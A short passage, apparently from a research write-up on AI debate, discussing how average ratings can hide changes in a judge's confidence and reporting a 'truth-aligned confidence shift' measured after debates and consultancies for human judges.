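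Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's token probabilities without letting it reason first, so their calibration curves describe only its immediate judgement. They suggest that the version without chat training would have given better-calibrated probabilities, but they ruled it out because of its position bias.

Average ratings also don't reflect changes in a judge's answer. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in the right answer before a debate and 60% confident in the wrong one afterwards. Its rating falls by 30 points, but its confidence in the right answer falls by 50 points, from 90% to 40%. Another judge might go from 80% confidence in the wrong answer to 80% in the right one. Its rating stays the same, even though the debate has corrected its mistake.

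For this reason, Rahman and colleagues also calculated a *truth-aligned confidence shift*, which is positive when confidence moves towards the correct answer. After debates, the average shift was +15.3 for people with mainstream views and +14.6 for sceptics. After consultancies, it was −12.6 and +6.9 respectively. Measuring this shift in AI judges, with identical prompts before and after the debate, would show whether their beliefs change more than their nearly constant ratings indicate.
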